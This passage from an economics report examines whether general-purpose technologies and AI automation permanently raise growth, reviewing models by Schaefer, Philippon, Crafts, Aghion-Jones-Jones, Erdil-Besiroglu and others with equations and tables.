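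They report that growth starts at about 0.05% a year and ends between 2% and 3%. (With their listed parameters, the growth formula gives a starting rate nearer 0.17%, which is still very slow.) In the run they describe as typical, the first new technology takes more than 40 years to appear, and growth stays low for a long time afterwards. Later technologies arrive more often, and growth climbs in waves, dipping after each arrival.

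The match with history shows that the model can produce a slow take-off followed by rising growth. It is not evidence that the model's mechanism caused the actual take-off, because the parameters were chosen to produce that match. A model in which better schooling or a growing number of researchers raised growth could fit the same few targets. The growth target is also probably too high for a model with a constant population, because part of the growth in total output in real economies comes from having more people.

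The spread of outcomes may be more informative than the average. Runs with identical parameters produced between 4 and 24 technologies over the 200 years. Actual history is like a single run. If the model is right, the same process could have produced less than half as many general-purpose technologies as the world actually had, or twice as many. That would make one history a poor basis for estimating how quickly such technologies arrive, and a worse one for estimating how that rate has changed.

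### A limit of 3.35% a year

Growth in this model cannot exceed 3.35% a year, however productive research becomes. The paper does not mention this limit, but it follows from equation 29, which defines growth as a fixed step of 3.35% multiplied by a probability, and a probability cannot exceed 1. An economy already growing by 2.9% can therefore gain less than half a percentage point more. A technology that made research ten times as productive, raising $B$ from 80 to 800, would lift growth only to 3.3%.

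In this report's terms, the model first looks like an acceleration but ends as a growth effect. The growth rate keeps rising for two centuries, and no one could tell from the data for those centuries that it was approaching a maximum.

The limit depends on the length of the model's periods, so it should not be read as a forecast. Each product can improve at most once per period, and a period is a year. If firms could try twice a year, with costs and profits otherwise unchanged, the same entry condition would give growth of about 4.2% instead of 2.6% at a $B$ of 40, and the limit would be 6.8%. If improvements could come at any moment, there would be no limit, and growth would rise almost in proportion to $B$.

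Whether growth then kept accelerating would depend on whether $B$ could rise without end. The maximum value of 6 that Schaefer and colleagues give for $B$ limits only how much it can gain in a year in their equation, and growth of 2% already requires a $B$ of about 18. They do hold $B$ back by measuring applied knowledge relative to research spending, which also grows. They explain in a footnote that this keeps the starting level of new technologies from becoming infinite.

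The model supports a permanent rise in growth, but how large the rise can be depends on its assumptions. Nearly the same equations could predict explosive growth if one assumed that research tools could improve indefinitely and that products could improve as often as the tools allowed.

### The list of 24 technologies

The claim that general-purpose technologies have been arriving faster is based on a list in Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's book *Economic Transformations* (2005). Schaefer and colleagues reprint the list and call the faster pace undeniable.

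| Period | Technologies on the list | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 9000–1000 BC | Domesticated plants, domesticated animals, smelting of ore, wheel, writing, bronze, iron | 7 |
| 1000 BC–AD 1400 | Waterwheel | 1 |
| 15th and 16th centuries | Three-masted sailing ship, printing | 2 |
| Late 18th to early 19th century | Steam engine, factory system | 2 |
| Mid to late 19th century | Railway, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity | 4 |
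| 20th century | Motor vehicle, aeroplane, mass production, computer, lean production, internet, biotechnology | 7 |
| 21st century | Nanotechnology | 1 |

The intervals between new general-purpose technologies have clearly shrunk over ten thousand years, though not as steadily as Schaefer and colleagues suggest. Writing, bronze and iron all appeared within about 2,200 years. The next technology listed, the waterwheel, came well over a thousand years after iron.

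The evidence is much weaker for the two centuries that the model covers. The list has four technologies in the nineteenth century and seven in the twentieth. If each of the 11 had been equally likely to fall in either century, there would have been about a 27% chance of seven or more falling in the twentieth.

Scholars also disagree about how many general-purpose technologies there have been since the Industrial Revolution. Bekar and colleagues cite *A New View of General Purpose Technologies* (Cantner and Vannuccini, 2012) for a split between those who recognise only two or three and those who accept many more. The short list is steam, electricity and, with some dispute, information technology. Three technologies have only two intervals between them, too few to establish a trend.

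Bekar and colleagues prefer a long list because they want to study how general-purpose technologies compete with and support one another, which is impossible if each era has only one. That is a good reason to include both the computer and the internet in a model of how technologies interact, but not to count them separately when measuring how often such technologies arrive. If the motor vehicle and the aeroplane count as uses of the internal combustion engine, the internet as a use of the computer, and lean production as a refinement of mass production, the twentieth century has three entries instead of seven. Treating the railway and the steamship as uses of the steam engine leaves the nineteenth century with two, and most of the acceleration between the two centuries disappears.

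The list probably divides recent history more finely than the distant past. The domestication of plants, which covered many crops, is a single entry, while two ways of organising a twentieth-century factory have one each. People also remember recent inventions better, and have had less time to learn which mattered. The economic historian Joel Mokyr's broader category of "macro inventions" includes spectacles and the weight-driven clock, both medieval, so a list drawn from it would fill some of the long gap before the sailing ship. Bekar and colleagues reject that category as too broad for their purposes.

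Another economic historian, Alexander Field, doubts that the concept identifies the right inventions. His examples are the cotton gin, which had a single purpose but arguably a large effect on productivity, and the felt-tipped pen, which has many uses but hardly any effect. Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen does not qualify, because their definition excludes technologies that have close substitutes. But they accept that technologies lie on a continuum and that some will always fall near the boundary, so moving the boundary slightly could add or remove several technologies.

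The most recent entries are the least certain. Nanotechnology is listed with a date of "sometime in the 21st century", which is a forecast. Promising candidates can also fail, as the hydrogen fuel cell has so far. Korzinov and Savin (2018), in *General Purpose Technologies as an Emergent Property*, argue that a technology becomes general-purpose through adoption, as more and more products come to rely on it. In their model, the likelihood of this depends on how knowledge spreads and how concentrated research effort is. On this view, a general-purpose technology has no single arrival date, and a large stock of knowledge does not guarantee that another will emerge.

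Even an accurate count would measure only how often technologies arrive, not how much each one adds. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, while the number of technologies on the list rose from four in the nineteenth century to seven in the twentieth. If the list is right and these technologies drive growth, the average one must have added less in the twentieth century, which is closer to van Zon and colleagues' model than to Schaefer and colleagues'. If the average one did not add less, the list probably exaggerates how much more often technologies arrive.

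## Tests of the theory on steam, electricity and computers

American growth has held steady at about 2% a year since 1870, while railways, electric power, motor vehicles and computers spread through the economy. This record is also a test of whether new technologies raise the growth rate permanently.

American income is growing more slowly than the 3% or so a year we would expect if electricity and the computer had each permanently raised growth by half a percentage point and nothing else had slowed it down. Economists can read this record in two ways. The economy may have a steady source of growth worth about 2% a year, with each technology adding a level effect on top. Or growth may have been bound to fade without new technologies, and each one arrived in time to keep it from falling.

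The level of income favours the second reading. If electricity had added 20% on top of steady growth, income in 1987 should have been about 20% above the 1880–1929 trend, but by Jones's figures it was about 5% below. The comparison is rough, because electricity had already affected income in the later years of that period. Still, the record looks more like the result of a succession of technologies, each making up for the fading effect of the one before.

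Neither reading includes a growth effect, though income data alone cannot exclude one. Each technology might have permanently raised the growth rate by about as much as the increasing difficulty of research lowered it. That would be a convenient coincidence, like the one Jones rejected when he found that growth had not risen despite a fivefold increase in research effort.

### Growth by constant amounts

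Income per person also depends on capital, schooling and how many people work, so its steadiness may hide changes in technology. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, looks at TFP directly and compares two models of it. The exponential model is the one that economists normally assume:

$$A_{t+\tau}=A_t\,e^{g\tau}$$

The alternative is additive:

$$A_{t+\tau}=A_t+b\tau$$

Here $A_t$ is TFP in year $t$, $\tau$ is the number of years that pass, $g$ is a growth rate and $b$ is a yearly gain. Each year's gain is proportional to current TFP in the exponential model but does not depend on it in the additive model.

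American TFP since the Second World War fits the additive model well. If TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it gains about 0.025 a year, so growth starts at 2.5%. Forty years later TFP has doubled, and the same gain amounts to growth of only 1.25%. Philippon fitted the additive and exponential models to data from 1947–1983 and extended them to 2019. Actual TFP stayed close to the additive model's straight line and fell far below the exponential curve. The additive model therefore predicts the productivity slowdown that has puzzled economists since the 1970s.

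Under additive growth, TFP rises in a straight line, but output per hour rises by larger and larger amounts because better technology makes more capital worth installing. As a percentage, however, growth gradually approaches zero.

### The forecasting contest

Philippon's main data, which Antonin Bergeaud, Gilbert Cette and Rémy Lecat compiled, cover 23 countries from 1890 to 2019. For each year he estimated the trend from earlier data only, then used each model to forecast TFP 10 or 20 years ahead. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of average TFP. (It is the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses.)

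| Data | Years ahead | Additive model | Exponential model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1947–2019 | 10 | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| US, 1947–2019 | 20 | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| US, 1890–2019 | 10 | 8.6% | 10.7% |
| US, 1890–2019 | 20 | 14.5% | 20.9% |
| 23 countries, 1890–2019 | 10 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| 23 countries, 1950–2019 | 10 | 10.2% | 16.2% |

The additive model could have forecast better by luck, so Philippon simulated 5,000 postwar histories in which growth was exponential. The additive model forecast better in about a quarter of them, but by as large a margin as in the real data in only 2%, and in 4% of those with a slowdown. These false alarm rates are low, but every simulated economy had a constant underlying growth rate. The test would presumably mislead more often if growth were exponential at a rate that drifted downwards.

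His second test, a Bayesian comparison, allows for such drift by letting both $b$ and $g$ change from year to year. It gives each model a starting probability, then updates the probabilities according to how well each model forecast what happened next. On American data, the additive model ends with a probability close to 1, even when the starting probabilities strongly favour the exponential model.

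Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) run the newest version of the test in *Is Growth Additive?*, with data extended to 2022. (Callum Jones, of the Federal Reserve Board, is not the Charles Jones whose work on research effort appears above.) They give the additive model a starting probability of 10%. That probability stays near 10% until the 1970s and then climbs to almost 100%. The result holds when both models are allowed sudden breaks in trend, even if the exponential model gets two breaks and the additive model only one. Robert Solow, who had data for 1909–1949, could not have told the two models apart.

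The evidence from other countries is less persuasive than the number of countries suggests, because many were catching up with the United States after the war, and growth normally slows as a country catches up, whatever is happening at the frontier of technology. In their abstract, Jones and colleagues claim strong evidence only for the United States and call the international data "consistent with" the additive model.

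### What a break in the trend means

A straight line can't describe all of history, because one that passes through 1 in 1947 and rises by 0.025 a year would put TFP at zero in 1907. The yearly gain must have been smaller in the past, and a statistical test shows one break in the American series, around 1933. Philippon estimates TFP for earlier centuries from British income per person and finds two more breaks. The table sets TFP to 1 in 1930, and its growth rates are calculated from his gains and levels.

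| Period | Yearly gain in TFP | Growth at the start | Growth at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1650 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1650–1830 | 0.00105 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.0046 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1930–2020 | 0.0418 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

Philippon links the breaks to general-purpose technologies. In an interview for the newspaper column *Here's the Secret Ingredient in Economic Growth*, he associated the break around 1650 with advances in agriculture and cottage industry, the one around 1830 with steam and iron-making, and the one around 1930 with electrification and the internal combustion engine.

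A break permanently raises the yearly gain in TFP, but not the growth rate. If a new technology doubles the yearly gain from 0.025 to 0.05 when TFP is 2, the growth rate rises from 1.25% to 2.5%, then falls back to 1.25% by the time TFP reaches 4.

| Years after the break | TFP without the technology | Growth | TFP with it | Growth | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.25% | 2 | 2.5% | 0% |
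| 40 | 3 | 0.83% | 4 | 1.25% | 33% |
| 80 | 4 | 0.63% | 6 | 0.83% | 50% |
| 240 | 8 | 0.31% | 14 | 0.36% | 75% |

Growth doubles at once, but within 40 years it has fallen to 1.25%. The lead over the economy without the technology keeps widening but never passes 100%. A break is therefore a very large level effect, with a temporary rise in growth that lasts for centuries. If capital earns a third of income, doubling TFP eventually multiplies income by about 2.8. People living through the first decades would have good reason to think the rise in growth was permanent.

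The timing of a break also matters much less if growth is additive. Philippon asks what would have happened if the American break had come in 1910 instead of 1930. In the exponential model, TFP in 2020 would have been 58% higher and labour productivity twice as high. In the additive model, TFP would have been 10% higher and GDP about 15% higher. He finds the exponential result wildly implausible, and it does seem too large, though nobody can observe the alternative history.

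Growth need not fade over a series of technologies. In a simple model at the end of his paper, Philippon assumes a small chance each year, at most 1%, that a new general-purpose technology arrives and sets a new yearly gain in proportion to TFP at the time. If each technology lasts 100 years and its yearly gain is 2.5% of TFP at its arrival, TFP rises 3.5-fold in every era and growth averages 1.25% a year. As in Helpman and Trajtenberg's model, average growth would rise permanently only if new technologies brought larger gains relative to TFP or arrived more often.

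The historical breaks became larger, from 0.35% of TFP in 1650 to 0.9% in 1830 and about 4% in 1930. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and the last is partly a product of the data, because Philippon's series switches from Britain to the United States in 1930, just as the yearly gain rises ninefold. In the American series alone, Jones and colleagues estimate that the yearly gain grew to about three and a half times its earlier size, from about 0.02 before the 1930s to 0.07 by 1950 (with TFP set to 1 in 1890).

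### Additive growth and φ

In the idea production function, constant research effort adds a constant amount of knowledge each year if φ is 0. Philippon therefore concludes that his results suggest a φ of 0. The exact value depends on how knowledge is measured. If a 1% rise in knowledge means a 1% rise in income, as in the discussion of φ above, knowledge is TFP raised to the power of 1.5, and the same linear growth in TFP gives a φ of about 0.33. Both values are well below the 1 that a permanent growth effect requires.

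But research effort has not been constant. The number of researchers in the leading economies rose roughly tenfold between 1950 and 2000. With a φ of 0, the yearly gain in TFP should have risen tenfold too, but it stayed flat. So either φ is below 0 or something else made research less productive. Philippon accepts that his model does not solve this puzzle, because it describes how TFP grew but not why.

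The economist David Weil raised a more basic objection in the same newspaper column. If one person's invention makes everyone 5% more productive, the next inventor works in a better laboratory, so discoveries should build on each other. Weil also saw no reason for the rate of invention to be fixed, since it depends on how hard the science is and how much research people do. His first point supports a φ above 0 but not necessarily a φ of 1, because a better laboratory may only partly make up for harder problems.

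The tests cannot show how far above 0 φ might be. Jones and colleagues say they could not reject models in which TFP curves upwards more gently than in the exponential model. A φ of 0.5 might well fit the data too. This hardly matters for the question of permanent growth effects, because better research tools have only a level effect at any φ below 1.

Philippon allows for one exception. He told the columnist that if each generation of robots in a factory built a better one, advances would multiply and TFP would grow exponentially. He considered such cases rare and left open whether AI would cause the next break.

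### Steam in the growth accounts

The dates of the breaks do not show what caused them. Growth accounting instead starts from one technology and adds up what it contributed. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, did this for Britain between 1760 and 1910, counting two contributions to the growth of output per worker: the increase in steam engines and railways per worker, weighted by their share of income, and the falling cost of steam power.

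His figures for 1870–1910 show how the second part works. The yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. British industry used about 9.7 million horsepower in 1910, so the saving was nearly £38 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over 40 years, this saving added only 0.05 percentage points a year to growth.

Steam spread slowly. James Watt patented his engine in 1769, but steam only drew level with water power in 1830, when engines made up about 1.5% of the capital stock. Early engines used too much coal. A Newcomen engine burned 30 pounds for a given amount of power, Watt's burned 12.5, and the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century burned 5. Steam's contribution to growth, including railways, therefore peaked in the third quarter of the century, about 80 years after Watt. (Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, the published article,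 puts the delay at about a hundred years.)

Even at its peak, steam added less to growth than the 0.68 percentage points a year that computers and communications equipment added in the United States between 1974 and 1990. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which biases the comparison somewhat against steam, but Crafts estimates that the adjustment accounts for only about 0.2 points.

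These results fit poorly with the idea that steam caused the break of 1830. Steam had contributed little by then, and the decades when it contributed most began about 20 years later. Crafts did not measure spillovers, such as the larger factories and cities that better engines made possible, but he thinks they too came mainly after 1850.

Crafts notes that growth accounting does not measure how much slower growth would have been without the technology. Without steam, investors might have built more waterwheels and canals, so steam's true effect could be smaller than the accounts suggest. It could also be larger, if steam made other investments worthwhile.

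### Electricity and computers

Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, applied the same method to steam, electricity and information technology, and judged that information technology was already contributing fairly heavily to growth before 1995. Yet American productivity grew slowly in most of those years. A technology can evidently contribute a good deal without raising total growth, as one would expect if it was replacing older sources of growth. Such replacement would also explain why Philippon finds no break for the computer.

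The boom that followed looks like a temporary surge. According to Brookings' *The Slowdown in Manufacturing Productivity Growth* (2016), American productivity grew by 2.8% a year between 1995 and 2004 and by less than half as much between 2005 and 2015. Slowdowns of similar size occurred in 28 of 29 other countries. The financial crisis does not fully explain them, because most of the slowdowns remain when 2008 and 2009 are left out, and considerable evidence indicates that they began earlier. A second wave of faster growth may still come, as it did with the transistor in Helpman and Trajtenberg's account.

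In a 2005 survey, Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau concluded that electricity and computers followed the same pattern, with turbulence and lower growth early on and higher growth later. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, object that this conclusion rests partly on a smoothed line of American productivity growth. Even if the pattern is real, it is consistent with either a temporary surge or a permanent rise in the growth rate.

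Ristuccia and Solomou tested whether electricity brought a lasting gain in productivity outside the United States. They compared electricity use per manufacturing worker with the trend in labour productivity in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan before the Second World War. Electrification accompanied a long-run gain in the United States, but not consistently in the other countries. They then compared 108 British industries in 1930 and 1935, and found at most a moderate link between electricity use and productivity.

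Part of the reason may be that the other countries had not got very far with electrification. In the mid-1930s their factories used about as much electricity per worker as American ones had in 1920, and British manufacturers paid roughly 50% more for it. Five years is also a short time for industries to rebuild their factories around electric motors, especially during a depression. The study is therefore better evidence against an automatic gain than against a large eventual one. It undermines any claim that a technology produces a particular rise in growth merely because it is general-purpose. As Ristuccia and Solomou argue, the depth of a technology's benefits and the speed of its spread matter as much as the number of its uses.

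The American evidence doesn't point to electricity alone either. The acceleration in labour productivity during the 1920s came almost entirely from manufacturing, where electric motors were spreading fast. But Philippon's break comes around 1933, and he cites Alexander Field's judgement that the years 1929–1941 were the most technologically progressive of any comparable period in American history. By then the country was also benefiting from the internal combustion engine and many later inventions.

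### Field's doubts about the concept

Field thinks the category of general-purpose technologies explains little. He compared eleven published lists of them and found that only steam, electricity and information technology appear on all eleven. In Ristuccia and Solomou's summary, Field argues that the criteria for inclusion are subjective and leave out changes likely to have had large effects on growth.

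People who count steam as a general-purpose technology apply the criteria loosely. Steam had few uses for much of its history, and Ristuccia and Solomou estimate that it took more than a century and a half after Newcomen's engine of 1712 to come into general use. Jovanovic and Rousseau's pattern of slow and fast growth would be hard to find in a technology that spread so gradually.

This criticism affects any test of the theory, because economists usually decide that a technology is general-purpose after they have seen how much it changed the economy. If they then find that growth rose while such technologies were spreading, the result partly follows from how they chose the technologies. Philippon avoids this problem when he dates the breaks, since he uses only productivity data, but it returns when he names the technologies responsible, because some candidate was spreading in most decades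 since 1700.

### The Industrial Revolution

The clearest lasting rise in growth came with the Industrial Revolution. Growth in Western Europe and the United States rose from about 0.1% a year before 1820 to more than 1% in the nineteenth century and nearly 2% in the twentieth. Growth went up even after steam's contribution faded, whereas it should have fallen back towards 0.1% if steam had caused the rise through a level effect alone.

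Steam came too late to have caused the first break in Philippon's estimates, which is more than a century before Watt's patent. The date of that break is uncertain, however, and the 2022 version of his paper puts it in the late 1600s. His estimates for the period are based on income per person, so they cannot separate better technology from longer working hours, which rose as cottage industries spread. Steam's contribution was still very small between 1780 and 1830, when British TFP grew by 0.3% a year, and the main inventions in textiles were designed for other sources of power.

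Technology as a whole mattered far more than steam. In *Productivity growth in the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2002) attributes the entire acceleration in British labour productivity to technological change, including the new equipment that embodied it. That acceleration let Britain support a fast-growing population without a fall in living standards. A broad change in how people produced useful knowledge fits this pattern better than any single machine, and is consistent with Mokyr's explanation that inventors had begun to understand why their techniques worked.

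The history of the steam engine offers some support for Mokyr. Engineers in Cornwall were using high-pressure steam early in the nineteenth century, but others put much more effort into developing it only after 1850, when the theory of heat explained its advantage. According to Crafts, steam also had no large effect until these years.

A one-time improvement in research would probably not have kept growth high for two centuries, however. Suppose φ is 0.5, and better science raised growth from 0.1% to 1.2% a year while research effort kept growing as slowly as before. By the idea production function, growth would have fallen to about 0.6% after 200 years. For growth to stay high, either φ had to be close to 1 or research effort had to grow much faster than it had before. The evidence on φ points to the second explanation, that countries kept putting more people to work on research as well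 as learning a better way to do it.

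## 2017 onward: Machines that replace labour in production

In the models so far, technology helps people produce and invent but cannot do either without them. Investment can add machines but not people, so the number of workers and researchers limits output. If machines took over tasks that people now do, more of the economy's work would depend on an input that investment can increase, and growth could rise permanently even if research became no easier.

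### Zeira's model

Joseph Zeira published the basic model in 1998. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones apply it to AI, which they treat as the latest stage in a process of automation that began at least 200 years ago.

Output in the model requires many different tasks. One worker produces one unit of any task, and after somebody has worked out how to automate it, one unit of capital can do the same. If firms divide capital and labour efficiently among the tasks, output is

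$$Y=AK^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

This is Solow's equation, except that the exponent on capital, α, is now the share of tasks that machines do, weighted by importance. It also equals capital's share of income. Automation raises α, which Solow's model holds fixed.

As in Solow's model, long-run growth of income per person is the growth rate of technology, $g$, divided by one minus the exponent on capital:

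$$g_y=\frac{g}{1-\alpha}$$

With $g$ at 1.2% a year, a rise in α from one third to one half lifts growth from 1.8% to 2.4%. This is a growth effect because growth stays at 2.4% even if no further tasks are automated. But automation only multiplies progress that comes from other sources. If $g$ were zero, long-run growth would be zero at any α below 1, and automation would have only a level effect.

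The table shows what happens as α approaches 1. It assumes that an economy growing at 1.8% automates once, that people keep saving the same share of income, that capital wears out at 5% a year, and that the switch to machines does not itself raise output.

| New value of α | Growth at first | After 50 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (no change) | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1/2 | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
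| 2/3 | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| 0.90 | 2.8% | 6.0% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 2.9% | 7.1% | 24% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 8.6% | no limit |

The long-run rate rises very steeply, but the economy also takes longer to get there, because it has to build the machines first. With α at 0.95, growth needs about 80 years to pass 10%. When machines do everything, output is simply $AK$, and with a saving rate $s$ and a depreciation rate $d$ it grows at

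$$g_Y=g+sA-d$$

With complete automation, the growth rate is $sA-d$, so growth accelerates as long as $A$ keeps improving. If $A$ stopped improving, the growth rate would stay constant.

The model fits the past badly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If α had risen that much, long-run growth would have gone from 1.8% to 6.3% a year. Capital's share of income actually went from 35% to 42%, and growth did not rise. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggest that people may have invented new tasks as fast as machines took over old ones, which would keep α constant. Aghion and colleagues prefer an explanation without new tasks.

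### Tasks that cannot make up for one another

Zeira's equation assumes that an economy can make up for a shortage of one task with plenty of another, but often it can't. A hospital with perfect record-keeping, for example, still needs nurses. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that sectors whose productivity grows fast, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of spending, while sectors that improve slowly take up a growing share. Because of this pattern, known as Baumol's cost disease, growth may depend more on essential tasks that are hard to improve than on the tasks an economy does well.

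Aghion and colleagues build the idea into the production function:

$$Y=A\left[\int_0^1 X_i^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\,di\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)},\qquad \sigma<1$$

Here $X_i$ is the amount of task $i$, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. (It is unrelated to the σ in Carlaw and Lipsey's equations.) At σ = 1 the equation turns into Zeira's. If σ is 1/2 and machines do a fraction $b$ of the tasks, it simplifies to

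$$Y=\frac{A}{\dfrac{b^2}{K}+\dfrac{(1-b)^2}{L}}$$

Suppose 100 workers and 100 machines each do half the tasks, and $A$ is 1. Output is 200. It rises to 364 with 1,000 machines and 396 with 10,000, but it can never pass 400 because the workers' half of the tasks limits total output. The workers' share of income rises from 50% to 91% and then 99%, because machine tasks become so cheap that people spend little on them.

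More automation raises the ceiling. If machines take over half of the tasks that people still do, the ceiling rises from 400 to 1,600, because the same 100 workers can concentrate on a quarter of all tasks instead of half. In this model, automation therefore has the same effect as making workers more productive. It also spreads the existing machines over more tasks, which by itself makes capital less productive.

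Each halving of the tasks left to people quadruples the ceiling on output, so if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks every year, the ceiling grows by about 2% a year. Aghion and colleagues simulate such an economy for 500 years. Growth settles at 2%, and capital's share of income levels off at around a third. With σ at 1/2, people would end the period doing less than 1% of the tasks but still earning about two thirds of all income.

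### Conditions for constant and explosive growth

For growth to be constant in this model, machines must take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never finish. Automation must also be the only kind of progress, unless machines improve at the tasks they already do by exactly enough to offset the spreading of capital over more tasks. Aghion and colleagues admit that this exact offset looks like a knife-edge condition, though they cite work in which firms might have reason to bring it about.

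They also simulate an economy in which other technology improves by 2% a year and automation goes just fast enough to hold capital's share of income constant. Growth then rises faster and faster for 150 years. When automation stops, growth eventually returns to 2%, because the tasks left to people limit it again.

Automation also must not outpace investment. In the example where σ is 1/2, suppose people invest 21% of output and capital wears out at 5% a year. If machines take over more than about 8% of the remaining tasks each year, labour stops being the scarce input, and growth approaches 16% a year, the fastest rate at which the economy can add machines.

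| What machines take over | Effect when σ is below 1 | Effect when σ is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Some tasks, and then automation stops | Level effect | Growth effect |
| A constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year | Constant growth while it continues | Acceleration |
| All tasks | Growth effect, or acceleration if machines keep improving | The same |

The column for σ = 1 assumes that other technology keeps improving. If σ is above 1, capital can drive growth alone once there is enough of it, even if machines cannot do everything. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek define transformative AI as AI that has this effect, making capital a close enough substitute for labour to sustain growth without more or better workers. They conclude that automating production alone would then raise growth dramatically.

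In their account, no sudden breakthrough is necessary. If firms can build a robot that does everything a worker does, at whatever price, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. In their model, with capital's share of income at one third, the robot becomes worth buying when it costs less than twice the economy's capital per worker. The United States has roughly $420,000 of capital per worker, so the robot would have to cost less than about $850,000, assuming it lasts as long as other equipment. Growth would change little at first, because when firms switch, the robot costs as much as the worker it replaces.

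### Weak links in the American record

The dispute over AI is largely about σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti, who call the tasks that hold back output "weak links", set it at 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use a range from 0.45 to 0.87. Both figures draw on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Jones and Tonetti regard such estimates as upper limits on σ because firms also automate more tasks when machines get cheaper, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than tasks are.

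They also point to computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If σ were above 1, such a large increase in cheap computing should have raised that share. This is good evidence about past computers, which needed people to use them, but weaker evidence about machines that could also do the users' jobs.

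Jones and Tonetti find that if American firms had stopped automating tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at their actual pace, the US would have lost 87% of its total factor productivity growth up to 2023. The gain from automating a task comes after the switch, because machines' productivity at a given task has grown 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. The switch itself adds nothing, since the machine and the worker cost the same at that point.

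These figures depend on how many tasks machines did in each year, which no statistical agency records. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks and estimate how far each was automated, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the lower bound on the gap between machines and people in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The claim that weak links limit output still holds under that assumption, but the measured contribution of automation does not.

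### How much nearly complete automation would add

Cognitive work accounts for perhaps a third of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that output would rise by less than 20% if machines did all of this work with infinite productivity. Erdil and Besiroglu use nearly the same equation and find that automating 90% of tasks could raise output a hundredfold. The results differ partly because they assume machines take over different amounts of work, so the table applies both formulas to the same case, in which machines become infinitely productive at 90% of tasks.

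| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and other inputs move to the remaining tasks | 100-fold | 27-fold |
| Nothing moves | 10-fold | 2.7-fold |

Erdil and Besiroglu assume that all the resources machines make redundant move to the remaining 10% of tasks. Jones and Tonetti's formula, which they offer as a warm-up to their full model, keeps the amount of the other tasks unchanged. Whether resources move matters more here than which of the two values of σ is used. Probably only some would move, and it would take time, since a programmer can't retrain as an electrician overnight and not every programmer would make a good one.

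The productivity of machines is also limited. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that if AI added only nine times the existing input to each task, even full automation could raise output at most tenfold. They estimate that all the world's computers in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

Even the hundredfold gain is a level effect. It would count as explosive growth, which Erdil and Besiroglu define as more than 30% a year, only if output rose a hundredfold in less than 18 years. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, doubts that firms could change so fast. He points to the slow electrification of factories and to automatic telephone exchanges, which took nearly a century to replace hand-operated switchboards. A hundredfold gain spread over 50 years would mean growth of a little under 10% a year.

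Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the last tasks to be automated matter most. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 1/2 and machines are plentiful, automating the first 5% of tasks raises output by 11%, while going from 90% to 95% quadruples it. Steady automation would therefore bring slow growth for decades and very fast growth near the end. The argument holds if automation gets that far, but fails if the last few per cent are tasks that machines cannot do or that people will not let them do.

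### Digital workers

Erdil and Besiroglu's stronger argument does not depend on a one-time gain. They take an ordinary production function in which technology never improves, and let firms invest in AI systems that work as well as people. Both labour and capital can then grow through investment, and output grows at a constant rate forever. That rate exceeds 30% a year if

$$\bar c\le s^{10/7}\times \$150{,}000$$

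where $s$ is the saving rate and $\bar c$ is the cost of one digital worker. They put $\bar c$ at about $15,000, from the hardware prices of 2023 and a rough estimate that the human brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second. A saving rate of 20% would then be enough, which is ordinary for a Western country.

The result depends heavily on how much a digital worker costs. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, which is within the range of expert estimates, a digital worker costs $150,000, and people would have to save their entire income. Falling hardware prices may solve that problem, since by Erdil and Besiroglu's figures they halve every two and a half years. But chips also become obsolete quickly. If they lose 30% of their value a year, the necessary saving rate doubles from 20% to 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached. The calculation also leaves out robots.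 An industrial welding robot costs around $100,000, and by the same formula an economy in which every digital worker needed one would have to save more than 80% of its income.

Rinehart overstates the case in objecting that explosive growth requires firms to adopt AI without friction and data centres to get permits immediately. Erdil and Besiroglu show that delays of a few years between investment and benefit would reduce growth only slightly, and China has sustained growth of around 10% a year while building an enormous stock of ordinary capital. But growth of 30% a year would be twice as fast as in China's best years, and no economic model has been tested at such speeds. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

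### Land, energy and the length of a boom

Even if machines did all the work, they would still need land, energy and materials. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed supply of these to the model and assume that their owners earn a constant 5% of income, slightly more than natural resources earn today. Full automation then raises capital's share of income from 33% to 95%. In Zeira's formula, with $g$ at 1.2%, this permanently raises long-run growth from 1.8% to 24% a year. With scarce land, automation therefore has a huge growth effect but does not make growth accelerate indefinitely. If machines are poor substitutes for land, land limits output and growth eventually falls.

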